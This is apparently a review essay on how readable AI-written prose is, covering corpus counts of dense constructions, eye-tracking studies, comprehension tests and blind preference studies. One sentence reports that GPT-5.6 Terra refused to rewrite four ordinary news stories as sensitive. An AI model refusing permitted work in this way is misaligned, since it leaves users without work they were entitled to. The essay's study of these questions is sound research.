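The evidence for reading difficulty is strongest for rare word sequences. Most studies of surprisal and reading time take a word's probability from a neural language model, but Shain and colleagues also tested a much simpler model based on how often short word sequences occur in a collection of text. Its estimates also predicted reading times, though less accurately than GPT-2's. Because the simple model ignores everything except the last few words, it may overestimate how surprising "verified red" is to a programmer who has been discussing failed tests for an hour.

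Clark and colleagues used two measures of this kind. The first is the number of unattested pairs per 1,000 pairs of neighbouring words. A pair is unattested if its two words never appear side by side in a reference collection of human text. The second is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. An average of 7 bits gives a perplexity of 128, as if each word were one of 128 equally likely options.

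The long dependency in the sentence about the cat puts seven words between "cat" and "is".

In an object relative clause, the noun being described is the object of the clause's verb, as in "the reporter who the photographer sent to the editor", from the harder of Grodner and Gibson's two sentences. The easier sentence has a subject relative. *The Frequency of Rapid Pupil Dilations as a Measure of Linguistic Processing* reports a German experiment in which participants answered 92.3% of questions correctly after subject relatives and 63.8% after object relatives.

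Most of the evidence comes from sentences about people, though, and object relatives about things are easier. According to *How language production shapes language form and comprehension*, English speakers readily say "the toy that the girl splashed", but if the girl splashed a boy, they say "the boy that was splashed". Readers have therefore learned to expect object relatives about things, but have little experience of ones like "the boy that the girl splashed". Object relatives are also easier when the clause contains a personal pronoun such as "you". Reali and Christiansen (2007), in *Processing of relative clauses is made easier by frequency of occurrence*, found that with these pronouns, object relatives are more common than subject relatives and were read faster.

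In all six of Clark and colleagues' examples, the object relative clause describes a thing, and in four it contains "you" or "they". "The job you hate" is about as easy to read as an object relative can be. A higher count of these clauses is therefore weak evidence of difficulty unless they resemble the ones in the experiments.

Stacked nouns leave readers to work out which noun goes with which. They can group three nouns in two ways, four in five ways and five in fourteen, although usually only one grouping makes sense. "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" became the title of a 1980 book of newspaper blunders because readers can take "bite" as a verb. Readers seem to recognise short, established compound words whole but build new ones from their parts, as Hyönä, Pollatsek and colleagues found in *An eye-tracking study of reading* (2020). If the same is true of noun stacks, "money market funds"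 is easy for anyone with savings. "Class-time shutdown requirement", one model's phrase for a rule that phones must be off during lessons, takes more work. Clark and colleagues' measure counts both phrases.

Readers can usually understand a verb newly made from a noun, but brain recordings suggest that they first have to reconsider the sentence's grammar. It is hard to decide which verbs count as new. Clark and colleagues used a program to pick out verbs that people mostly use as nouns, then had an automatic classifier judge each one. None of their listed examples ("cushions", "categorize", "masking", "staging", "pooling" and "mirrors") should trouble an adult reader, though "calendar it" probably would, at least briefly.

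Brain recordings also show a response to inanimate subjects with verbs such as "eat". *Category Mistakes Electrified* reviews studies of sentences such as one in which eggs would only eat toast and jam at breakfast. The verb produced a P600, a brain response that researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence. A suitable context can remove the oddity. *A Model of Online Temporal-Spatial Integration for Immediacy and Overrule* describes an experiment with a story about a singing peanut that is crazy about a girl, where "in love" fits the peanut and "salted" doesn't. Similarly, programmers routinely write that a function "expects" a number, and they may no longer notice the metaphor.

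### A dense sentence taken apart

Claude Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" after fixing bugs in a software project. To understand it, a reader has to know or guess several things:

- A behavioural test is a short program that checks what the code does.
- Testing tools show failures in red, so a red test is one that failed.
- "The original" is the code before the model changed it.
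- The failures are good news, because a test that fails on the old code can detect the bug.

A plainer version is "I ran each new test on the old code and it failed, as it should, so the tests can detect these bugs." It has 22 words instead of 9. An experienced programmer might prefer the short one, but the user was playing a project owner who didn't know every part of the code and wanted plain explanations.

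The only source of difficulty in the sentence that the count detects is "verified red". It can't detect the missing explanation of why failure is good. The count can also flag sentences that are easy to read. Claude Sonnet 5 told someone, "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." Eight words separate the subject from its verb, and guitars don't teach, but most people will understand the sentence at once and some will enjoy it.

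### How the study worked

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier when Clark and colleagues collected the text, mostly in September 2026. These were four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from the Llama family and three from Olmo. The team collected text in three settings:

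| Setting | Machine text | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 120 conversations (12 models, 10 topics) | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 45 sessions (9 models, 5 software projects) | Posts on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites |
| Essays | 980 essays (14 models, 7 school assignments, 10 essays each) | 2,934 highly rated essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 |

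Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in chat and coding. The chats began with fixed messages, such as one from a 40-year-old wondering whether it was stupid to take up the guitar, and ran for up to 12 replies. In the coding sessions, the model being tested had to find and fix bugs and then answer the owner's questions. For these sessions, Clark and colleagues counted only the last message of each turn, not the notes that models write between steps.

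For rare word sequences, inanimate subjects and verbs made from nouns, the team compared models directly with people only in the essays. There, it scored the students' and the models' word sequences against Wikipedia. The subtitles and StackExchange posts couldn't provide a human score for chat and coding because the team had used them to decide which word pairs are rare. The team didn't count the other two constructions in those collections.

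Clark and colleagues adjusted dependency length for sentence length, because long sentences have room for long dependencies. Suppose a person's and a model's dependencies both average 2 words in short sentences and 3 in long ones. If 80% of the person's dependencies are in short sentences but only 20% of the model's are, their overall averages are 2.2 and 2.8. Giving short and long sentences equal weight yields 2.5 for both, which correctly reflects that they build sentences alike. Clark and colleagues used five length groups, weighted by the mix of sentence lengths in Wikipedia. They left out sentences of more than 30 words, which may well be the ones that strain memory most.

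To separate wording from content, they also used a program to translate every sentence into Japanese and back, which produces a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. If "calendar it" returns as "put it on the calendar", the model could have written that instead. If a topic requires unusual words, both versions should contain them.

### What the counts showed

Nearly all the frontier and near-frontier models used more unattested pairs than the paraphrases in every setting, and their text had higher perplexity. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Object relatives with "that" were less common in the models' text than in the paraphrases, so the models seem to leave out the optional "that" more often.

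All nine of these models used inanimate subjects with verbs like "eat" and rare sequences of words more often than the students did. In conversation, most of them also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that" than the human collections.

The essays changed less under translation than the chats and coding replies did. Their dependencies stayed the same length or became slightly longer after the round trip, and the rate of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Each essay answered a single request, so Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges lead models to compress their prose. But genre could also explain the difference, since an essay for a school principal is a different kind of writing from a report on a bug. Comparing a model's first and twelfth replies in the same chat would help separate the two explanations.

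The small models wrote most like the students on the measures of rare sequences and of verbs, except for Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The difference between the original text and its paraphrase grew from the base version to Instruct and again to Think, where it was as large as for the frontier models. All three versions have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the increase, and later training is the most likely cause. But this is only one model family, and the comparison across all three versions comes from essays alone because the base version couldn't hold a conversation. A software quirk also gave Think a different background instruction from the other models.

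The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the measures linked to difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons across all three settings. In eight of the comparisons, the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap. If the models wrote alike and the comparisons were independent, Opus 5.5 would score lower in at least 19 about once in 9,000 tries. The comparisons aren't independent, because a phrase like "verified red" raises both the number of unattested pairs and the perplexity. Even so, the result agrees with Graphite's finding that Opus 5.5 is closer than its predecessor to human word frequencies.

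### How far to trust the comparisons

Translation programs tend to produce common wording, so almost any text would lose some rare phrases if translated into Japanese and back, and a novelist's prose would lose many. The fall in rare pairs therefore doesn't show by itself that the models write strangely. The small models provide a partial check. The same program changed the Llama texts very little, so the frontier models' texts evidently contained more unusual wording. Translating the students' essays in the same way would be a better control.

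The choice of Japanese affects some constructions more than others. Japanese relative clauses have no equivalent of "that", so any "that" in the English translation has to be added by the program. The models' text may seem short of "that" partly because the program tends to add it. Japanese writers also tend to avoid inanimate subjects with verbs of action, which could make these subjects less common in the text translated back into English. The comparison with students doesn't have this problem, and it supports the result for inanimate subjects.

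Film subtitles are a poor match for chat. Characters in films speak in short lines, often about things the audience can see, while a chatbot may have to explain why sunsets are red. A good science teacher's written answer would probably also have longer dependencies and more stacked nouns than a film script. One chat sentence that Clark and colleagues list for its unattested pair mentions what "most internet advice glosses over". That wording may be unusual in a film, but few readers would find it hard to read.

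The essays are a closer match because people and models had the same assignments. But the people were roughly 11 to 18 years old, and nobody asked the models to write like students. A newspaper columnist might also use more rare word pairs than a 14-year-old. The team didn't correct the students' spelling, so misspelt words could have inflated the human count of unattested pairs, but the models still had more.

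Each model had only ten chats and five coding sessions. Clark and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their intervals from whole conversations, so one conversation full of odd phrases would widen the interval, but this can't make up for the narrow range of topics. They also compared the models with the paraphrases on eight measures in 35 combinations of model and setting, which makes 280 comparisons. At the usual threshold, about 14 of these would look significant by chance alone, and the team didn't adjust for that. A single significant result for one model is therefore weak evidence, but the agreement across models and settings is harder to dismiss.

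### Linking a construction to comprehension

Clark and colleagues relied on older experiments to link each construction to reading difficulty, and didn't test any readers themselves. The older experiments mostly used sentences that researchers had written to be hard to read.

Research on contracts shows how to make the connection directly. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) began with a similar count, comparing contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about 10 million words. The contracts contained far more rare jargon, passives, unusual capitals and centre-embedded clauses (clauses in the middle of another clause).

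Contracts often put a definition between a subject and its verb. An invented example is "The proposal (meaning the plan that the auditors submitted in March, with any later changes) needs a two-thirds vote." The alternative is to write "The proposal needs a two-thirds vote" and define the proposal in a second sentence.

They then ran two experiments in which 184 people read excerpts with or without these features and answered questions about them. People understood and remembered less of the excerpts with these features, even if they had experience with such texts. According to MIT News' *Objection*, moving the definitions out of the middle of sentences helped the most, and replacing "lessee" and "lessor" with "tenant" and "landlord" also helped, but removing the passives and capitals made no difference.

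So a construction can be far more common than in ordinary writing without making the text harder to read. Some of the six constructions in machine prose may be equally harmless. The contract experiments give the most support to the measures of long dependencies and rare wording, although a rare word such as "lessor" is different from a rare pair of ordinary words such as "verified red". The experiments provide no evidence for the claims about inanimate subjects or verbs made from nouns.

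In Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*, Ken Adams, who writes a standard manual on drafting contracts, dismisses the research. He points out that the researchers' own improved example is still a mess, because it fixes one problem and leaves the rest. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to repair a text by lowering a score. It doesn't undermine the experiments, which tested whether a given change helps, not whether the resulting text is good.

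People also write this way when they think the occasion demands it. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 80 people, not selected for legal training, to write laws and to describe similar laws for tourists. The laws contained more centre-embedded clauses than the descriptions. In the same research, official US laws also had longer dependencies than news, fiction and academic writing. So a model that wrote like a statute would be hard to read, but its style would still be human.

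The same method would work on machine prose. Researchers could remove one construction at a time from the coding replies while keeping the meaning, then ask programmers what the model had changed and why. If the programmers answered equally well with and without the verbs made from nouns, taste would be the only reason to remove them.

### How prose can be formulaic and unusual at once

In these counts, AI prose was full of word pairs that are missing from large collections of human writing. It can still be formulaic, as many readers say, because a model can keep repeating a phrase that people rarely write. Opus 5, for example, used "verified red" four times in one conversation, and the phrase never occurs in the human reference text.

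If a phrase never occurs in a million words of human writing but appears once in every 2,000 words of a model's reports, readers will find it odd at first. Those who read 20,000 words of the reports a week will see it ten times and may well get sick of it.

A model can also repeat a pattern while changing the words in it. For example, it might write that a plan was eating its own schedule, a meeting was eating its own agenda and a test was eating its own output. Graphite's frames, such as "less like a _ and more like", capture this kind of repetition, whereas a count of rare pairs captures only the unusual words that fill the gaps.

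In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) checked how often text from Pythia, an older family of open base models, contained token sequences that never occurred in its training data. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in human text written after the training data ended. Of ten-token sequences, 93% were new in Pythia's text and 98% in the human text. Pythia therefore produced new token pairs more often than people did, but also repeated more long sequences from its training data.

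The long strings are weak evidence about style, because many were software licences and standard pieces of code. The result for pairs also depends on the model. McCoy and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found the opposite in smaller models, where only 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and their training data may explain the disagreement. They also found that cautious decoding, such as a low temperature, makes a model repeat more of its training data. None of these models had been trained as assistants, so the figures don't show how Claude or GPT writes today.

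*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unusual wording is also good. In the study, 26 professional writers judged phrases from 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages by two open models, OLMo and the newer OLMo-2. A phrase counted as creative if it was judged to make sense alone, fit the passage and be original. In about 91% of judgements on the rarest quarter of phrases, the phrase failed at least one of these tests.

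Rarer phrases were less likely to fit in the models' passages, but not in the human-written *New Yorker* passages. For each standard deviation of rarity, the odds that a phrase fitted dropped by about 38% in OLMo-2's passages and about 16% in OLMo's.

In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that a phrase was creative were about half those for the human passages. The writers objected to GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" and praised a human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here", which contains no unusual words. These are judgements of fiction, where readers expect to make some effort, and a phrase that fails in a story might fail for other reasons in a bug report. But they show that a rare phrase from a model is less likely to work than an equally rare one from a skilled writer.

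Rare phrases also become familiar to people who read them every day. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) suggests that readers may get used to the style if its main problem is unfamiliarity, but that practice can't remove the limits of memory. A programmer could learn what "verified red" means by its third appearance, and the phrase might then save time. But even after a hundred reports, the programmer would still have to remember a subject until its verb appears eight words later.

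## Reading times, eye movements and comprehension tests

Clark and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether machine prose is harder to understand. In some experiments, people read machine text more easily or understood it better than human text, and in others they did worse. Much of the difference between these results comes from the human text used for comparison, which might be a passage by Kierkegaard, a medical summary for the public or a hospital letter.

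### Reading times from a program

Only one study here covers a model released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra. Cekini and colleagues used a program called RoBERTa-RT to predict reading times for 496 news articles and the model's rewrites of them. They did not test readers, because recording eye movements over that much text would have taken a great deal of work.

The program learned to predict the average total time that readers spent on each word, including when they looked back at it. It learned from eye-tracking records for 78,881 words in *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopaedia entries. Cekini and colleagues then tested it on six *Guardian* articles that were not in its training data and on a separate collection of short passages with different readers. In both tests, its typical error was about 8% of people's actual average time per word.

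The originals were 500 Reuters stories, ten by each of 50 journalists. The model was prompted to use its own wording. It refused four of the stories as sensitive.

The rewrites have fewer but longer words, so their predicted reading time is slightly longer per word but slightly shorter overall. The originals average 511 words of 4.95 letters, or about 2,530 letters, and the rewrites average 496 words of 5.25 letters, or about 2,605. Per letter, the predicted time fell from about 46 milliseconds to 44. Total time is the best of these measures, because someone who wants the facts of a story doesn't care how many words or letters they take up. The predicted total is about a second and a half shorter for the rewrites, out of nearly two minutes.

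The change in reading time per word also varied a lot between articles, with an average rise of 1.6% and a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about three rewrites in ten were quicker to read per word than their originals. Articles whose words had become longer tended to show the largest rises (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation with the change in surprisal was 0.44.

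The study lacks an important control, a human rewrite of the original. A writer who must retell a story in new words can't reuse the obvious ones. If the original says that a committee "rejected" a plan, the rewrite may have to say that it "declined to endorse" it. A journalist with the same instructions might also have used longer and rarer words, and a model that wrote the story first might have used "rejected".

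### What readers' eyes do

Two studies that recorded people reading found opposite effects. In the first, a Danish team wanted to know whether machine text could replace human text in reading experiments. Brown (2025), in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*, describes how the team had Microsoft's Copilot imitate Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, whom they chose as easy, medium and difficult reading. They tried about 60 versions of the prompt and sent some of the passages to a literature professor at Cambridge for advice on which prompts produced the closest imitations. Twelve or 13 adults (published accounts differ) then read six short texts each, some by the three writers and some by Copilot.

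Readers' eyes made shorter stops on Copilot's passages, and more of them per second. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of less mental effort and of reading that was closer to skimming. The two measurements are not independent, though, because more stops fit into a second when each is shorter. Copilot also used shorter sentences and fewer long words than the human authors, so its passages may have been easy to read for the same reasons a simple human text is.

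Readers' pupils, however, were slightly larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than for the originals. Pupils widen with effort, and also with interest.

Short fixations can also mean that readers weren't paying much attention. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaze alone can't show comprehension, so researchers also need evidence such as recall or task accuracy. The Danish participants answered comprehension questions, but Brown doesn't give their scores.

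In *Through the Eyes of the Viewer*, Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz (2025) showed 82 native Arabic speakers a ten-minute episode of a British comedy drama. Half saw professional Arabic subtitles and half saw subtitles by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o group looked at the subtitles for an average of 80 seconds, compared with 44 for the other group, and their average fixation lasted 287 milliseconds, compared with 184.

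Some of the reported statistics are inconsistent. The abstract gives 48% more fixations for GPT-4o, but the averages in the results (285 and 233) differ by 23%. Given how much individual viewers varied, a difference that size between two groups of 41 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The difference in fixation length would arise by chance far less often.

The viewers also used webcams, which are less precise than laboratory equipment. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (2026) recorded the same readers with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at once. First fixations on uncommon words averaged 281 milliseconds on the webcam and 190 on the tracker. But the difference between uncommon and common words was nearly the same on both devices (16 and 14 milliseconds), so webcams may be good enough to compare two groups.

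Bad translation is a more likely explanation for the extra time viewers spent looking at GPT-4o's subtitles. GPT-4o translated "effete" as "nice" in one line and often got Arabic gender and number wrong. About 43% of the dialogue contained idioms, wordplay, cultural references or similar difficulties. Viewers with advanced English, who could most easily notice a mismatch with the dialogue, spent 27% of their viewing time on GPT-4o's subtitles, compared with 21% on the professional ones. Viewers of the professional version also did better on a comprehension quiz, although Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz don't give the scores.

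People may therefore have looked longer because they had to reconcile a wrong subtitle with the scene. That is extra work, but we can infer little from it about how awkward phrasing affects readers of a correct English report.

### When only the label changes

Readers' beliefs about the source could also affect how they read. Yerushalmi, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Text Origin (AI or Expert) on Credibility*, gave 12 people two ChatGPT texts of 270 words. They labelled one as AI-generated and the other as the work of a human expert, and swapped the labels for half of the readers. Fixations averaged 220 milliseconds with the AI label and 215 with the expert label, not a significant difference. Readers found the text more credible with the expert label.

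This doesn't rule out an effect of belief on effort. An experiment that compares 12 people with themselves will miss an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized, about half the time, and smaller effects more often. If readers search harder for the reason behind an odd phrase when they think an expert wrote it, the extra time should appear at the odd phrases, and an average over 270 words could easily hide it.

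Small samples are common in this field. Resulbegoviq and colleagues reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies of AI-generated text, images and video, with 778 participants, or about 34 per study. No single gaze pattern held across the studies. Where a study had other evidence about why people looked longer at something, the reason was more often difficulty, uncertainty or checking than liking.

### Sampling methods and kinds of text

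Models wrote all the texts in EMTeC, the eye-tracking collection by Bolliger and colleagues, so it can show which machine texts are easier than others, but not whether human ones would be easier still. The models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B Instruct and WizardLM) are about three years old. Each used five ways of choosing tokens:

- Greedy search always takes the most likely token.
- Beam search builds several versions in parallel and keeps the most probable one.
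- Ancestral sampling is ordinary sampling from all the tokens.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Suppose the word after "the committee" has a 50% chance of being "rejected", 30% "declined", 15% "shelved" and 5% "binned". Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 keeps only "rejected" and "declined". Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 also keeps "shelved", because the first two add up to only 80%.

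Bolliger and Jäger (2025), in *Genre Matters*, used these records to compare six kinds of text. Poems took the most effort at every stage, with longer first readings, more backward jumps and more rereading. Fiction and non-fiction took the least, and summaries and news articles were close to average. Averaged over all kinds of text, the sampling methods mostly made no significant difference, but some methods did better or worse for particular kinds:

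| Kind of text | Easier to read with | Harder to read with |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | Ancestral sampling, top-k | Top-p |
| Fiction | Beam search | Top-p, ancestral sampling |
| Non-fiction | Top-p | Top-k |
| Summaries | Top-k | Beam search, ancestral sampling |
| News articles | Top-p | Top-k |

The effects show no obvious pattern across types of text. Top-k sampling helped with summaries but made news articles harder to read. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that poems benefit from some unpredictability and stories from coherence, but they had no specific hypotheses at the start, and such explanations are easy to find once the results are known.

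Some of the pattern may be chance. The analysis tests 120 combinations (five kinds of text, four methods and six measures), and about six would look significant even if sampling had no effect. The collection also has too few different texts for the analysis to account for the peculiarities of each one, so a couple of awkward poems could make top-p sampling look bad for poetry in general.

The analysis may also hide part of the effect of sampling, because it adjusts for each word's length, frequency and surprisal. Sampling methods work by making likely or unlikely words more common. If beam search makes a text quicker to read by choosing predictable words, the adjustment removes that benefit from the results, even though readers would still notice it.

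### Medical summaries for the public

Much of the research that tests comprehension directly concerns plain-language summaries, which explain medical research to people without training.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found that readers understood more from human-written summaries than from those written by a language model. They took 50 abstracts that already had human-written plain language summaries and had a model write six more for each, with prompts that asked for qualities such as simplicity and coherence. The 150 readers rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions that were the same for every version.

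Readers gave the human and machine summaries similar ratings, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. When they wrote down what they remembered, they did slightly better with some of the machine summaries, but the difference was not significant. The prompts also had little reliable effect, since the summaries written to be as simple as possible got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

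Some of these readers were probably careless. They earned a dollar per summary, and only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed a stricter check. That check was severe, because it dropped anyone who failed an attention question or whose completion time fell outside the middle half. But the comparison between human and machine summaries used all 1,346 responses, including those from people who weren't paying attention.

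Readers' scores on the questions also depend on both wording and content. If a summary leaves out a fact needed to answer a question, its readers will get that question wrong however clear the sentences are. To test phrase choice alone, researchers would have to check that every version contained the same facts.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, did better in *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared its summaries with expert summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Each of 50 people read three summaries of each kind. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the model's. With the model's summaries, 27 people scored higher, 13 lower and 10 the same.

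But the two conditions differed in more than authorship. Before reading a machine summary, people asked a chatbot at least three questions about the study, and GPT-5.2 wrote a summary tailored to their interests. They may have learned some of the test answers during the conversation. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice could have raised their scores on the machine summaries.

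The expert summaries may also be easy to beat. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) cites earlier studies that found Cochrane's summaries generally difficult to read. Comparing a model with them doesn't show how it would do against a good medical journalist.

### Simplified originals

The largest experiment compared difficult human writing with versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash (*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, 2025). Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues used 31 excerpts from medical papers, legal texts, philosophy and other demanding material. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read originals, simplified versions or both, and excluded anyone with a background in the subject.

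People answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would score 20%. If people guessed blindly whenever they didn't know an answer, the share of questions they could answer without guessing rose from about 30% to 35%.

| Subject | Gain in correct answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical papers | 14.6 |
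| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 3.9 |

Some people could look back at the text while answering and others could not. Scores were up to 9 points lower without the text, but simplification still raised them by about 4 points. The comparison matters because people who can see the text may just search it for the answer. Guidroz and colleagues used short excerpts in the main study because they had noticed in a pilot that long texts turned the task into a search.

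The system that wrote these texts differed greatly from an ordinary chatbot, because the team, all at Google, had put its prompt through 824 rounds of automatic improvement. In each round, other Gemini models scored the results for readability and subtracted points for lost, added or distorted information. The experiment shows that a model can write more clearly than some experts when its developers work hard at it, but not that the prose people get by default is clear.

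### A letter that patients must act on

Hospital discharge letters tell patients what to do after they go home. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), members of the public read one of two versions and answered questions about it. The median score was 2 out of 5 for the 166 people who read the traditional letter and 4 for the 175 who read the AI-generated one.

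The AI group did better on every item except finding the date of the follow-up appointment, where the difference was not significant. A date is as easy to read in bad prose as in good prose if the reader can find it, so better wording may have had little room to help on this item.

The researchers didn't assign people to the letters strictly at random, and the AI group contained more healthcare workers. About a quarter of each group dropped out. The dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because to cancel it, almost everyone missing from the AI group would have had to score 0 and almost everyone missing from the other group would have had to score 5.

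### The designs compared

| Study | Readers | Machine text | Compared with | Measured | Result for machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cekini and colleagues | None | GPT-5.6 Terra rewrites | Reuters originals | Predicted reading time | Slower per word, quicker overall |
| Brown | 12 or 13 | Copilot imitations | Three Danish authors | Eye movements, pupils | Shorter fixations, some larger pupils |
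| Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz | 82 | GPT-4o subtitles | Professional subtitles | Eye movements | Longer fixations, more time |
| Yerushalmi and colleagues | 12 | ChatGPT texts labelled "AI" | ChatGPT texts labelled "expert" | Eye movements, credibility | Similar reading, less credible |
| Bolliger and Jäger | 107 | Texts by three older models | One another | Eye movements | Depends on kind of text and sampling |
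| Guo and colleagues | 150 | Medical summaries | Human summaries | Questions, recall | Fewer correct answers, similar recall |
| Chan and colleagues | 50 | Personalised GPT-5.2 summaries | Expert summaries | Questions | Higher scores |
| Guidroz and colleagues | 4,563 | Gemini simplifications | Difficult originals | Questions | More correct answers |
| *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* | 341 | Discharge letter | Traditional letter | Questions | Higher scores |

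Machine text did best against writing for specialists and against standard hospital letters. It did worse against summaries that people had written for the public, at least in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Chan and colleagues found the opposite, but their readers could also question a chatbot. The newer model may also have contributed to their result, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### What easy reading leaves out

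People may read a text quickly because it is clear or because they are reading carelessly. To tell which, a study needs both a reading time and a comprehension score for the same text. None of the results above on machine and human writing includes figures for both.

Suppose people read two reports of a committee meeting and answer five questions about each. They spend 60 seconds on the first report and get four answers right, then spend 40 seconds on the second and get two right. The second report would seem easier from the shorter reading time an eye tracker records, but its readers get three correct answers per minute of reading, compared with four for the first.

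In Guo and colleagues' study, standard readability formulas, which rely on word and sentence length, rated every machine version as easier than the human summaries, yet readers understood the machine versions less well. Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic measures against readers' comprehension scores, including one based on how well a language model could predict the words. The only measure significantly related to comprehension was one that checks whether questions about the subject can be answered from the text.

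Word-by-word measures can miss difficulty that appears later. Bolliger and Jäger found that surprising words in the poems they studied had less effect than usual on first reading but more effect on the time readers spent going back. They suggest that readers expect odd words in a poem and keep going, then have to return to work out how they fit. A reader of a dense report might do the same with the phrase "verified red".

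Readers' sense of ease isn't a reliable substitute for comprehension tests. In Guo and colleagues' stricter sample, people who rated a summary higher understood it slightly better. Among Chan and colleagues' readers, ratings had almost no relationship with comprehension (a correlation of at most 0.08 in either direction). Most of them rated everything highly, so the ratings did little to distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

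Comprehension tests also don't measure whether a text is accurate, since a reader can understand a false sentence perfectly. When Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries without information about the reader, the source supported 97.6% of the claims they checked. When the prompt included a profile of the reader, this fell to between 92% and 95%. The summaries written with a profile fitted readers' needs better, but readers would have had more to check and no way to tell from the prose which claims were unsupported.

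### Recent models and real decisions

GPT-5.6 Terra is the only 2026 model in these comparisons, and its reading times came from a program rather than from human readers. The newest model whose text people read was GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and most of the others were GPT-4o or older. None of the experiments used prose by the Claude models that Clark and colleagues examined, although complaints about dense writing mostly concern Claude.

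The tasks also differed, because the models in the medical experiments had instructions to explain something to the public. A coding agent reporting on its own work usually has no such instruction, and the reader may have asked only for the work. A good score for a simplified medical paper is therefore weak evidence that a project owner can understand the agent's report.

Few readers had to act on what they read. The people who read the discharge letters weren't the patients, so none of them had to take the right dose or turn up on the right day. Participants in Das and colleagues' study had to respond to drone alerts, but those were short spoken messages.

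After reading an email, the manager in the workslop survey spent an hour or two getting colleagues to restate it. An eye tracker or a multiple-choice test would not have measured that time. An experiment could include it by giving people a report and a decision to make, such as whether to approve an agent's changes to a program. The researchers would time them until they decided, count every question they sent back, and check whether the decision was right.

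## Which prose readers prefer, and where experts and other readers disagree

Researchers learn which wording readers prefer by asking them to choose between passages without telling them who wrote each one. A comprehension test can't show this, because it only measures what readers took from a text. The blind comparisons provide the strongest evidence that language models can choose phrases well.

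### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared language models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both imitated well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, both received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages by that author, a description of the author's style and details of what should happen in the new passage. The writers had no time limit.

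GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from the instructions alone. The researchers then made 30 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each trained further on the complete works of one living author, except for the passages on which they had based the test.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by a language model. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. No writer judged their own work.

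The researchers report the 10,920 choices as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the machine's passage 80% of the time, its odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the human passage's odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human passage. The percentages below, calculated from the ratios, are how often readers chose the machine's passage.

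| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closer in style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

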